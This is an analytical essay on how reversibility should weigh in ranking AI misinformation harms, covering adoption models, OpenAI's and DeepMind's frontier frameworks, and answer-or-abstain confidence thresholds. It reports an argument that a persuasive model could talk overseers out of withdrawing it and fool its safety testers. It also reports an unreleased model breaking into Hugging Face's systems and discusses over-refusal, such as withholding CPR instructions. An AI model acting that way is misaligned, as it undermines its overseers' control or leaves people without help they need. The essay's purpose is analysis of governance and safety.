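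Economists who study AI disagree about how that learning happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to do serious damage, and disinformation is one of the paper's examples. If it does, some industries that have switched can't switch back. People learn as time passes without a disaster, no matter how many industries have switched.

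On these assumptions, industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows. This result depends mostly on irreversibility, because the formula for deciding when an industry should switch multiplies the expected loss from a disaster by the chance that the industry can't switch back. If that chance were zero, the industry should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when potential damages are large, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it is improving faster, because its capacity to do damage grows with its abilities.

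Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the alternative, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. If adoption is also reversible, the case for delay disappears, and it can even make sense to adopt a technology whose expected effect in the first period is harmful. Suppose the health feature had only a 75% chance of being good. It would then have an expected result of −0.5 in period one, but the company would learn from its use and could expect 4.5 in period two. (The people hurt in period one may not be the ones who benefit later, which a sum of costs and benefits doesn't show.)

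If learning needs real use and adoption is irreversible, the best choice may be a partial release. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have the technology. Applied to the original health feature, the model favours a release to 60% of users in period one. The expected results are:

- Period one: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- Period two, if the feature is good and everyone gets it: 0.8 × 6 = 4.8
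- Period two, if it is bad and the company notices, so that only the first 60% continue to suffer: 0.2 × 0.6 × (−12) = −1.44
- Period two, if it is bad, nobody notices and everyone gets it: 0.2 × 0.4 × (−20) = −1.6

These add up to 2.24, compared with 1.6 for a full launch and 0.8 for waiting.

The 60% figure depends on the assumption about discovery, which is probably too pessimistic for a common harm. If the feature has a million potential users, releasing it to 1% of them reaches 10,000 people. That may be enough to reveal an error that injures one user in 100, but probably not one that injures one in 100,000.

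Both kinds of learning seem to apply to AI-generated misinformation. Pharmacists can check a model's drug doses before anyone relies on them, so it makes sense to wait for the results. It is much harder to find out in a laboratory whether people with a health chatbot stop seeing their doctors. To learn that, a company may have to release the chatbot to a small group and watch what they do.

Option value can also matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value justified more conservation but that ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. The same is true of the health feature. If the harm of a bad feature were 24 units per period instead of 20, an irreversible launch would be worth exactly zero, so even an analyst who ignored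 option value would have no reason to launch.

### Whether everything is irreversible

One objection is that "irreversible" does not describe a special kind of harm. Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working will never get that afternoon back. By the same reasoning, the aspirin patient's five days of poor hearing are as irreversible as the gentamicin patient's 30 years.

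That doesn't follow, because reversing a harm means restoring people to their earlier position, not undoing the past. The aspirin patient's loss is reversible even though the patient cannot get the five days back.

But reversibility in that sense comes in degrees, and it can change as medicine improves. If doctors learn to regrow the cells of the inner ear, the gentamicin patient's loss may prove reversible. The objection therefore makes it hard to defend a principle that classifies every harm as either reversible or irreversible, but it is only a minor problem for one that gives more weight to harms that are harder to undo.

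### Counting the same loss twice

A more serious objection is that giving irreversible harms extra weight may count the same loss twice. Sunstein raises this possibility when he describes irreversibility as an aspect of seriousness that acts as "a kind of amplifier". Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, largely because death is irreversible. An assessor who has counted the deaths has already taken that irreversibility into account.

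Suppose an assessor scores the gentamicin patient's hearing loss at 10 points a year, for a total of 300 over 30 years. The assessor then doubles that total because the loss is irreversible.

30 × 10 × 2 = 600

But the loss already scored 300 instead of 10 because he will never recover. Doubling the score adds another 300 points, although no further harm to him has been identified.

Irreversibility also matters because it removes the hope of a cure, as a defender might point out, but the same score can account for this. If two people with ten years to live go deaf, and only one of them has a 50% chance of a cure after a year, that person can expect 5.5 years of deafness instead of ten.

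0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

The chance of a cure has already lowered the score without any separate adjustment for reversibility. The score can also already reflect a lack of substitutes. If an assessor gives hearing a high score partly because nothing can replace it, multiplying that score for irreplaceability counts the same fact twice.

Option value can cause the same mistake. The OECD chapter warns that it is a reminder to decide rationally, not an extra component of a forest's value. A company that compares launching now with waiting, as in the table, has already counted option value. If it then marks down the irreversible launch from 1.6 to reflect lost flexibility, it counts that loss twice.

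An assessor can avoid double counting by deciding what the first score measures. A separate reversibility rating adds duration and the chance of repair if the first score measures how bad a harm is at a given moment, but it counts them twice if that score measures the total harm over a lifetime. The United Nations definition of severity lists scale and irremediability separately, so it works best if scale means how grave the harm is while it lasts.

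Double counting is a good objection to a fixed multiplier, but it isn't a reason to stop asking about reversibility. Assessors can just as easily leave a loss out. A month-long product test, for example, will record only the first month of deafness that lasts 30 years. Asking separately whether each injury will heal is an easy way to catch such omissions.

### When refusing does the irreversible harm

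Withholding true information can also do irreversible harm, because people sometimes need it urgently. Giving irreversible harms more weight therefore does not always favour refusing to answer or removing a claim that might be false. If a woman whose husband has collapsed asks a chatbot how to do chest compressions, and it refuses and tells her to consult a professional, he may suffer brain damage within minutes. A social media company could also do irreversible harm if it mistakes a genuine warning about poisoned tap water for a rumour and deletes it.

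American courts have faced this problem in environmental cases. Sunstein describes how some courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, so they usually stopped a project if officials had not studied its effects properly. They made an exception where stopping the project would itself do irreparable damage. For instance, a court would not close a logging road if that would prevent workers from removing diseased trees and the infection could spread through national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. It added that environmental injury is often permanent, so the balance will usually favour protection if such injury is likely.

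The reply to the objection is to apply the principle to refusals as well as answers. Suppose answering a certain medical question permanently injures one user in 10,000 because the answer is sometimes wrong, and refusing permanently injures three in 10,000 because they don't get help in time. Both options cause irreversible harm, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either, and the company should answer because fewer people will be hurt. The decision about the health feature can change in the same way. If waiting left people without advice during an epidemic and caused more than 3.2 units of additional harm that a launch would prevent, the company should launch even though it couldn't undo the consequences.

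This reply makes the principle fair but less decisive, because one permanent harm can't settle a case when there may be another on the opposite side. The principle is also hard to apply evenly. If a chatbot tells somebody to take a fatal dose, there may be a transcript, a grieving family and a lawsuit, but if it refuses to help and somebody dies, the death may look like bad luck. A company that responds only to the harms people blame on it will probably make its chatbot refuse too often.

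### A small scar against a month of panic

The remaining objection is that a tiny permanent harm shouldn't outrank a vast temporary one. Suppose one false answer leads a man to treat a wart with a harsh chemical, which leaves a small scar on his forearm for life. Another starts a rumour that a city's air is toxic. For a month, a million people sleep badly, keep their children indoors and live in fear, until they learn that the air was safe all along. Then life returns to normal. (A real panic would almost certainly cause some permanent harm, such as road deaths, so the example has to assume that this one does not.)

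The objection refutes absolute priority, the view that any irreversible harm is worse than any reversible harm, however large. On that view, the scar is worse than the panic. If the view also applies to risks, a company should prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a scar before it does anything about the panic. Since almost any answer to a practical question carries some tiny risk of permanent injury, temporary suffering would almost never affect a decision.

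Absolute priority for irreversible harms also gives too much weight to small differences in how long a harm lasts. A scar that fades completely after 49 years would rank below the panic, but one that lasts 50 years, until the man dies, would rank above it.

Giving irreversible harms extra weight produces a more sensible result. Suppose one day of panic for one person counts as one unit, and the scar bothers the man a hundredth as much each day for 50 years.

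Scar: 0.01 × 365 × 50 = 182.5

Panic: 1,000,000 × 30 = 30,000,000

The panic is about 164,000 times as bad as the scar. Multiplying the scar's score by ten because it is permanent would raise it to only 1,825. These numbers are guesses, but the ratio could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and the panic would still rank as worse.

A defender of absolute priority might give it up for scars and keep it for grave harms such as death. It seems wrong, after all, to let someone die to spare any number of other people a headache. But people drive to the pharmacy for headache tablets despite a tiny chance of dying on the way. Most of them don't seem to be making a mistake, so a small enough risk of death can be worth taking to avoid temporary pain.

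Defenders of absolute priority for deaths cannot easily distinguish small risks from certain deaths when a product has a very large number of users. If a health feature carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing each user and ten million people use it, the expected number of deaths is ten. Under absolute priority, the company could release the feature only if it prevented at least as many deaths as it caused, even if it spared millions of people weeks of pain.

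A better argument for strict rules is that people do not trust themselves to weigh things well under pressure. Sunstein compares this to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. A company that expects to be tempted by a launch deadline might decide in advance that its chatbot will never give certain instructions, whatever the benefits seem to be at the time. Such a rule can be wise even if it is occasionally wrong. But this is a reason to distrust the company's judgement about particular cases, and it does not show that an irreversible harm, such as a scar, is worse than a reversible one, such as a panic.

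### The version that survives

Irreversible harms should still weigh more than reversible ones when the two are equally bad while they last. The gentamicin patient is worse off than the aspirin patient because he will lose far more hearing over his life and nothing can replace it. His injury deserves as much extra weight as the expected permanent loss adds, counted once. That amount varies between harms, so no single multiplier could be right for both a scar and a death.

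Decisions need a separate adjustment when a choice could lock in a harm and waiting would reveal whether the harm is real. Decision-makers should then require more than a positive expected benefit before making that choice. The size of the adjustment depends on how much they would learn by waiting, how soon they would learn it, and whether they would act on it. If they would learn nothing, the adjustment is zero, even if the harm is permanent.

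Neither part gives permanent harms absolute priority, and both apply to refusals and delays as much as to answers and launches. They also leave open a question of fairness that adding up harms and benefits can't answer. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on those least able to bear it. If a company holds back a good health feature for a year, the delay may mostly harm people who have no doctor, since those who can call one will hardly notice.

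## How companies, laws and public bodies use reversibility to rank harms

An organisation can use reversibility in at least four ways: to exclude some harms from a safety rule, to define grades of severity, to add weight to a harm in a wider judgement, or to decide which harm to deal with first. The choice matters more for misinformation than for most dangers, because false beliefs often do damage slowly and someone could usually have corrected them in the meantime.

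### How OpenAI's filter works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a clear example of a filter. In this document OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, explains how it looks for abilities that could make its models extremely dangerous. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI "tracks" an ability, which means testing new models for it and preparing safeguards in advance, if the risk meets five criteria:

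- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to having the ability.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale described above.
- **Net new:** nobody could already do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

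For a harm that meets the other four criteria, the last one is easier to meet than it looks, because the "or" means that only one of the alternatives has to apply.

| | Somebody could feasibly repair it | Nobody could feasibly repair it |
|---|---|---|
| People feel it at once | Tracked | Tracked |
| People feel it slowly | Not tracked | Tracked |

A cyberattack that blacked out a country for two weeks would meet the criterion even though engineers restored the power, because people would feel the harm at once. Only harms that are both slow and repairable fail to meet it. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. It describes the risk from self-improvement as "potentially irremediable".

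Another reason everyday misinformation falls outside the framework is that OpenAI tracks abilities, which become more dangerous as models improve, whereas a wrong drug dose is a failure of ability. One wrong dose is also far below the severity threshold. A model that told millions of people the same wrong dose might meet that threshold, but none of the three tracked categories covers it. OpenAI says it handles less severe harms through other safety measures.

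The filter therefore matters mainly for persuasion, a model's ability to change what people think and do. Somebody can use that ability to spread truth or falsehood, but the cases that worry people are mostly disinformation.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of the framework. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, and did not even move it to the list of "research categories", where it keeps risks that do not yet meet the criteria but might later. (Nuclear and radiological weapons went onto that list at the same time.)

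OpenAI gave three reasons for the change in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). First, it said that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Second, it said that it had other ways to deal with the risk, and listed its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Third, it said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

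It did not say which criterion persuasion fails, but it could fail several. Governments and advertisers could persuade people on a huge scale long before 2021, so the risk is "net new" only if AI makes persuasion much cheaper or more effective. The harm may not be severe enough, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to what somebody persuaded people to believe. It may also be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, because opinions tend to change gradually and other people can argue back.

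Persuasion can also do sudden harm. If a model persuaded thousands of coastal residents to ignore an evacuation order, they could drown that evening. A filter that accepts or rejects persuasion as a whole category has to treat that case the same way as a slow change in political attitudes.

According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats such as models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns about the framework.

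### Whether persuasion can prevent its own correction

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay from his newsletter, argues that the "instantaneous or irremediable" requirement is what excluded persuasion. This is an inference. It was the only technical explanation he could find, and he notes that Meta proposed the requirement first. (OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria.)

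Mowshowitz partly defends the requirement. He thinks there is good reason to leave a harm out of a framework for catastrophes if people can deal with it after it starts, even imperfectly. The option value argument supports his view where withdrawing a product would stop the harm.

Mowshowitz objects that persuasion might not stay correctable. Suppose a health chatbot gives bad advice and injury reports start to arrive. Normally, the staff would conclude that the chatbot is at fault and withdraw it. But if the chatbot is extremely persuasive and the staff discuss the reports with it, it might convince them that the injuries have another cause. They could still withdraw it as easily as before, but they would no longer want to. A model that persuasive could also convince its safety testers that it is not persuasive. Mowshowitz adds that it might convince other AI systems as well.

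The argument identifies a gap in OpenAI's wording. A measure is feasible only if the people in charge are willing to take it, but "feasible measures to remediate" sounds as if it depends only on technology and money. The model would need to persuade only the few people who could switch it off, not a whole country.

How much this matters depends on how persuasive models become. The old framework's highest threshold was a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. The effects of misinformation measured so far are much weaker. The damage from Hameleers's fake speeches, for instance, had largely faded within a week, though those speeches were videos, which can't answer a doubter's questions as a chatbot can.

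A company could partly remedy this by giving people who never talk to the model, and who see only the raw injury reports, the power to withdraw it. This would work less well if they relied on another AI system to summarise the reports.

Mowshowitz has a simpler complaint that doesn't depend on a model with extraordinary powers. A company needs to measure a risk before it becomes serious, and one that waits until persuasion is dangerous may find out too late. This seems to be the stronger objection. Measuring an ability costs much less than halting a product, so the filter for what to measure should let more through than the filter for what to stop. OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category without promising to delay a single release. (Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended this too, though chatbots do tend to agree with the person asking.)

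### How manipulation came back in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four "systemic" risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples include influence operations and election interference.

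The newer document sets a much lower threshold for severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in the Preparedness Framework. Its definition of a systemic risk also doesn't require the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. The words "single incident" might still exclude slow harms, since a rumour that leads thousands of parents to skip a vaccine over several years is hard to describe as one incident. But OpenAI says only that its definition includes risks that meet these figures, so it may still cover such a rumour.

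OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the severity and probability of those three, and has tiers of ability for each. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach there "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

That preference still assumes that the harm can be reversed. Through monitoring, OpenAI can find that somebody is using a model to spread a false election date and close the account. This works well if the election is a month away, but if it is tomorrow, OpenAI may only be able to record the damage. Some risks appear only in use, as Gans's model of learning from adoption allows, so OpenAI may be right that laboratory tests would miss many influence operations. But it would then need to show that it can detect and stop them before the harm becomes permanent.

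The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. One of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be approaching the highest threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promised a broader approach to monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention persuasion. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

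These events show how much a place on the tracked list can matter. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level and said that the company would restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The break-in prompted some of these steps, but the framework required stronger safeguards for Astra in any case. It would have required nothing for a model that had made an equally large advance in persuasion.

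### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A critical capability level is a degree of ability at which the company plans extra measures against severe risks. The current version on the company's list, version 3.1 from 17 April 2026, still places harmful manipulation among the misuse risks, beside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

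The September definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". It includes no test of reversibility. It considers only how much people's beliefs and behaviors change and in what context, so a model that could be misused to run a slow campaign against a vaccine could qualify even if doctors had years to respond.

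But changing beliefs is not in itself harmful. A campaign that persuades a million people to take their blood pressure tablets also changes behaviour systematically and substantially, and DeepMind's definition excludes it only through the word "misused". That word also excludes accidental errors, such as a chatbot unintentionally misleading a nurse, which OpenAI's list leaves out too.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes how its researchers test for manipulation. They record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to use no AI, talk to a model that is not explicitly told to steer them, or talk to one that is. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, observe how participants behave, and explain the experiment to them. They assess both how well manipulation works and how often the model attempts it.

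This design can show whether a conversation changed somebody's mind that day, but not whether the change would have lasted, which an assessor would need to know to judge reversibility. Researchers could find out by contacting participants again a week or a month later, but they would have to delay the explanation for some. That would be hard to justify if the false belief concerned a medicine.

The two companies are closer in practice than their lists suggest, because DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory. The clearest difference is that DeepMind has developed tests with human participants for this ability, while OpenAI relies more on monitoring after release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the latest version an improvement overall but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement. If the company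 can privately decide that no model has reached the manipulation threshold, the threshold is of little use.

### Reversibility as a grade

OpenAI grades the abilities it tracks as High or Critical, but it does not use reversibility to distinguish them. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI comes closest to considering reversibility when it explains the Critical level for biology, noting that society would have few safeguards against a novel disease.

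Medical regulators do consider permanence when grading software. In the IMDRF grid, long-term disability is one of the outcomes that make a condition critical. The grid covers misinformation, though it doesn't use the word, because its categories depend on what could happen to a patient if the software is wrong. For example, shingles around the eye can permanently damage sight without prompt treatment. An app that wrongly tells someone with a rash near the eye to wait a week therefore belongs in a higher category than one that gives the same bad advice about a sprained ankle.

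The grid counts serious decline of any duration as well as permanent harm, so both blindness and a dangerous but curable infection can rank near the top.

Duseja's proposal is also a grading scheme, but it gives reversibility more weight, so companies have a stronger reason to dispute whether a harm is reversible. For example, if a government treated damage to public trust as irreversible when it lasted more than a year, a company whose chatbot spread a false story about an election would have an incentive to commission a survey showing that trust recovered within a year.

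One advantage of grades is that companies know their obligations in advance. A developer can look up the category for its eye app before building it, and a patient's lawyer can check the same category later.

### Reversibility as a weight

Raman and colleagues use reversibility as a weight, which makes a harm count for more or less without deciding the outcome alone. The UN definition of severity uses it the same way.

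Using reversibility as a weight can keep slow harms in a ranking when using it as a filter would exclude them. In one hypothetical case, a model helps somebody fake an official all-clear during a tsunami, and 2,000 people drown that night. In another, a model helps somebody spread a false story about a vaccine, and 500 children a year die of a preventable disease. Health authorities could end the damage after three years if they acted well, but otherwise it would continue for ten.

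The tsunami case meets OpenAI's last criterion because people feel the harm at once. The vaccine case probably fails it, since the deaths come slowly and the authorities have a feasible remedy. There could be 5,000 deaths, each irreversible, but the criterion is about whether anyone could stop the outcome as a whole, not whether the victims could recover.

An assessor who weighs the harms can instead estimate the authorities' chance of success. If it is 70%, the expected number of deaths is higher than in the tsunami case.

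0.7 × 1,500 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 2,550

The same calculation can account for Mowshowitz's objection. If the people behind the story also use the model to discredit the health authorities, and the chance of success falls to 30%, the expected number rises.

0.3 × 1,500 + 0.7 × 5,000 = 3,950

A persuasive model can make an outcome less reversible even though each death is equally permanent. A filter that classes remedies only as feasible or not feasible cannot capture this difference. A gradual loss of public trust can also make an outcome less reversible.

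The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the 70%. An assessor who wanted the vaccine case to rank below the tsunami could say that the authorities had a 95% chance of success, which gives 1,675 expected deaths. Any estimate above about 86% reverses the ranking, and nobody can measure the chance precisely enough to rule out such an estimate. Weights therefore leave a lot to judgement, and an assessor under commercial pressure may judge badly.

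A filter still depends on judgement, even if it looks firmer. OpenAI had to decide that persuasion fails its criteria, and outsiders still have to guess why. But they could see that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list, and within days people were arguing about it in public. A change from 70% to 95% in an internal spreadsheet would probably attract less attention.

### Reversibility as an order of response

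Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies that can't address all harms together should start with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. The principle was not written for AI, but it suits false answers well because a company may discover several at once.

Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. that its chatbot has made two mistakes. It has told 5,000 people that they can register to vote until Friday, but registration closes at 5 p.m. today. It has also been describing a teacher as a convicted child abuser. One small team can fix both mistakes and notify the people who saw the false answers, but each mistake will take four hours.

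The accusation may well be the more severe harm, but if the team fixes it first, the correction about registration will go out at 5 p.m., which is too late. The two parts of Principle 24 conflict here, and the principle does not rank one above the other.

The team can decide which error to correct first by comparing how much worse each harm gets with delay. Suppose the accusation does 100 units of harm if corrected by 1 p.m. and 110 if corrected at 5 p.m. The registration error does no lasting harm if corrected by 1 p.m., but does 40 units if people miss the deadline.

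Registration first: 0 + 110 = 110

Accusation first: 100 + 40 = 140

The team should fix the registration error first, even though the accusation is worse. (The teacher might reasonably disagree, and would have a much better case if a mob were on its way to the school.)

Using reversibility to decide which harm to deal with first can produce the opposite order from using it as a weight. A weight ranks a permanent injury above a temporary one. But a victim whose injury is already permanent may lose little if the company waits a day, while someone whose injury is still treatable may need help now. If false dosage advice has killed one patient and another is still taking the tablets, the company should warn the second patient before it negotiates compensation with the first patient's family.

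OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they aren't yet sure what went wrong. This is sensible where the company can easily undo a pause but might not be able to undo a break-in.

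A company could respond to suspected misinformation in the same way, for instance by suspending a chatbot's answers about one drug while a pharmacist checks them. But if the doubtful answer explains how to treat a severe allergic reaction, the company should immediately replace it with instructions a doctor has already approved.

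## How sure a model should be before it answers

When a company suspends a chatbot's answers about a drug, it judges that silence will do less harm than a doubtful answer. The same choice arises with every question, since a model can either answer or abstain, by declining or replying "I don't know." The better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and on how a right answer, a wrong answer and silence would each affect the user.

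### The threshold for a single answer

Suppose a right answer is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs L, and silence is worth nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average value of answering is:

p × B − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p exceeds a threshold:

p > L / (L + B)

How sure the model should be depends only on the ratio of L to B. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right nine times out of ten to break even. The table sets B at 1 and uses invented values for L.

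| Question | L | Threshold | Wrong answers per 1,000 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to water a houseplant | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| A tax date, if a fee corrects the mistake | 9 | 0.9 | 100 |
| The dose of a child's medicine | 99 | 0.99 | 10 |

The formula quantifies inductive risk by requiring stronger evidence when the loss, L, is larger. Irreversibility raises the threshold by increasing L. For example, an assessor might multiply the loss from a wrong dose by five because an overdose could injure the child permanently.

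495 / (495 + 1) ≈ 0.998

The threshold rises by less than one percentage point, but the wrong answers it allows fall from ten per thousand to two. If the original 99 already accounted for the injury being permanent, the multiplier counts that permanence twice, and a model that was 99.5% sure of the dose would not answer when it should.

Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. In the simplest version, treatment has a benefit B for a patient who has the disease and a harm H for one who does not, so the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above H / (H + B). This is the same formula with H in place of L, and it can also count outcomes twice. *The threshold model revisited* points out that if the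 definition of a disease includes the outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent, those outcomes affect both the probabilities and the values.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong guess loses no points, so the threshold for answering is zero and a model scores best by always guessing. They propose telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points, as in the tax example.

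The thresholds in such a test can be arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a fair point about a general test, but a hospital that deploys a model for a known purpose can reasonably estimate L.

### When silence has a cost

Silence isn't always harmless. If it costs the user A, the model should answer whenever the average result is better than losing A, which lowers the threshold:

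p > (L − A) / (L + B)

Suppose a child with epilepsy has a seizure that will not stop. Her grandmother has the rescue medicine but not the instructions, and the ambulance is 40 minutes away. If L is 99 and A is 50, the model can answer at a much lower level of confidence than it would need for a question about a routine dose.

(99 − 50) / (99 + 1) = 0.49

Compared with silence, a right answer gains 51 and a wrong one loses 49, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right is worth giving. The same model should decline if somebody asks about the same medicine a week before a holiday, because they have plenty of time to ring a pharmacist. If silence would do as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is zero and the model should give its best guess.

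An assessor has to measure all these quantities from the same starting point. If a wrong dose would also leave the seizure untreated, L has to include the harm from the seizure. Leaving it out would understate L by 50 and make the threshold too low.

(149 − 50) / (149 + 1) = 0.66

The harm from not answering also depends on what else the user can do. If the grandmother can reach an emergency doctor by phone, A might fall to 1, and the threshold would go back up to 0.98. The model should then tell her to call the doctor.

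### Partial answers, checks and referrals

A model can also give part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as ways to express uncertainty, and suggest that a model should give the most useful response it is sure enough about. If a model is unsure of an exact date, it can answer "sometime in autumn". If it is 90% sure of a child's dose but 99.9% sure that the dose depends on the child's weight, it can ask for the weight and leave out the dose until it has checked it. A partial answer is less useful to the parent, but it is more likely to be right and usually less dangerous if wrong.

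Hedging helps less, because "I think it's 5 ml" is safer than "5 ml" only if the hedge leads the parent to do something different, such as reading the label.

Checking the answer first is often better than either answering at once or staying silent. Pauker and Kassirer's method has two thresholds for this reason. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats at once above the higher one. Instead of ordering a test, a chatbot could look up the dose in a drug reference. Suppose that the reference is always right, that the delay and computing needed to look something up subtract 0.1 from the value of the result, and that the model stays silent if the reference contradicts its answer. Checking is then better than silence if p is above 0.1 / B, and better than answering at once if p is below 1 − 0.1 / L.

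Houseplant: check if p is between 0.1 and 0.9

Child's dose: check if p is between 0.1 and 0.999

Checking the dose takes so little effort that the model should look it up whether it is 98% or 99.5% sure.

A model can also refer the question to a person or another model. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained several models with different penalties for errors, then passed maths problems from the most cautious model to the least cautious until one answered. This got 90% of the problems right, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. But it got 10% wrong, because the last model had trained with no penalty and answered almost everything the others had declined. Without that model, the chain got 6.9% wrong and left 4.6% unanswered. Passing a question to a less cautious model may be reasonable for maths homework, but a parent who asks about a dose needs a referral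 to somebody who knows more, such as a pharmacist.

### What calibration is and how researchers measure it

A threshold is useful only if the model has a good estimate of its chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare calibration to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

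In the same way, a model that gives 200 answers with 90% confidence should get 180 of them right. If it gets only 150 right, it is overconfident, and a rule that lets it answer at 90% confidence does harm. For the tax question, the average result per answer is:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error. The 200 answers above have a gap of 15 points. If the model also gives 200 answers at 60% confidence and gets 120 right, that group has no gap, so the expected calibration error is 7.5 points.

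Another measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 50% confidence scores 0.25. The score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This matters because a model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns 60% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which questions it should answer.

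High thresholds are hard to test. To be fairly sure that a model's error rate is below 0.2%, a tester would need about 1,500 answers without a mistake. The grading would also have to be extremely accurate. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the automatic grader agreed with carefully reviewed labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies. That is good enough for many comparisons, but not for distinguishing a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.8%.

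*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.117 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting, but 0.367 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

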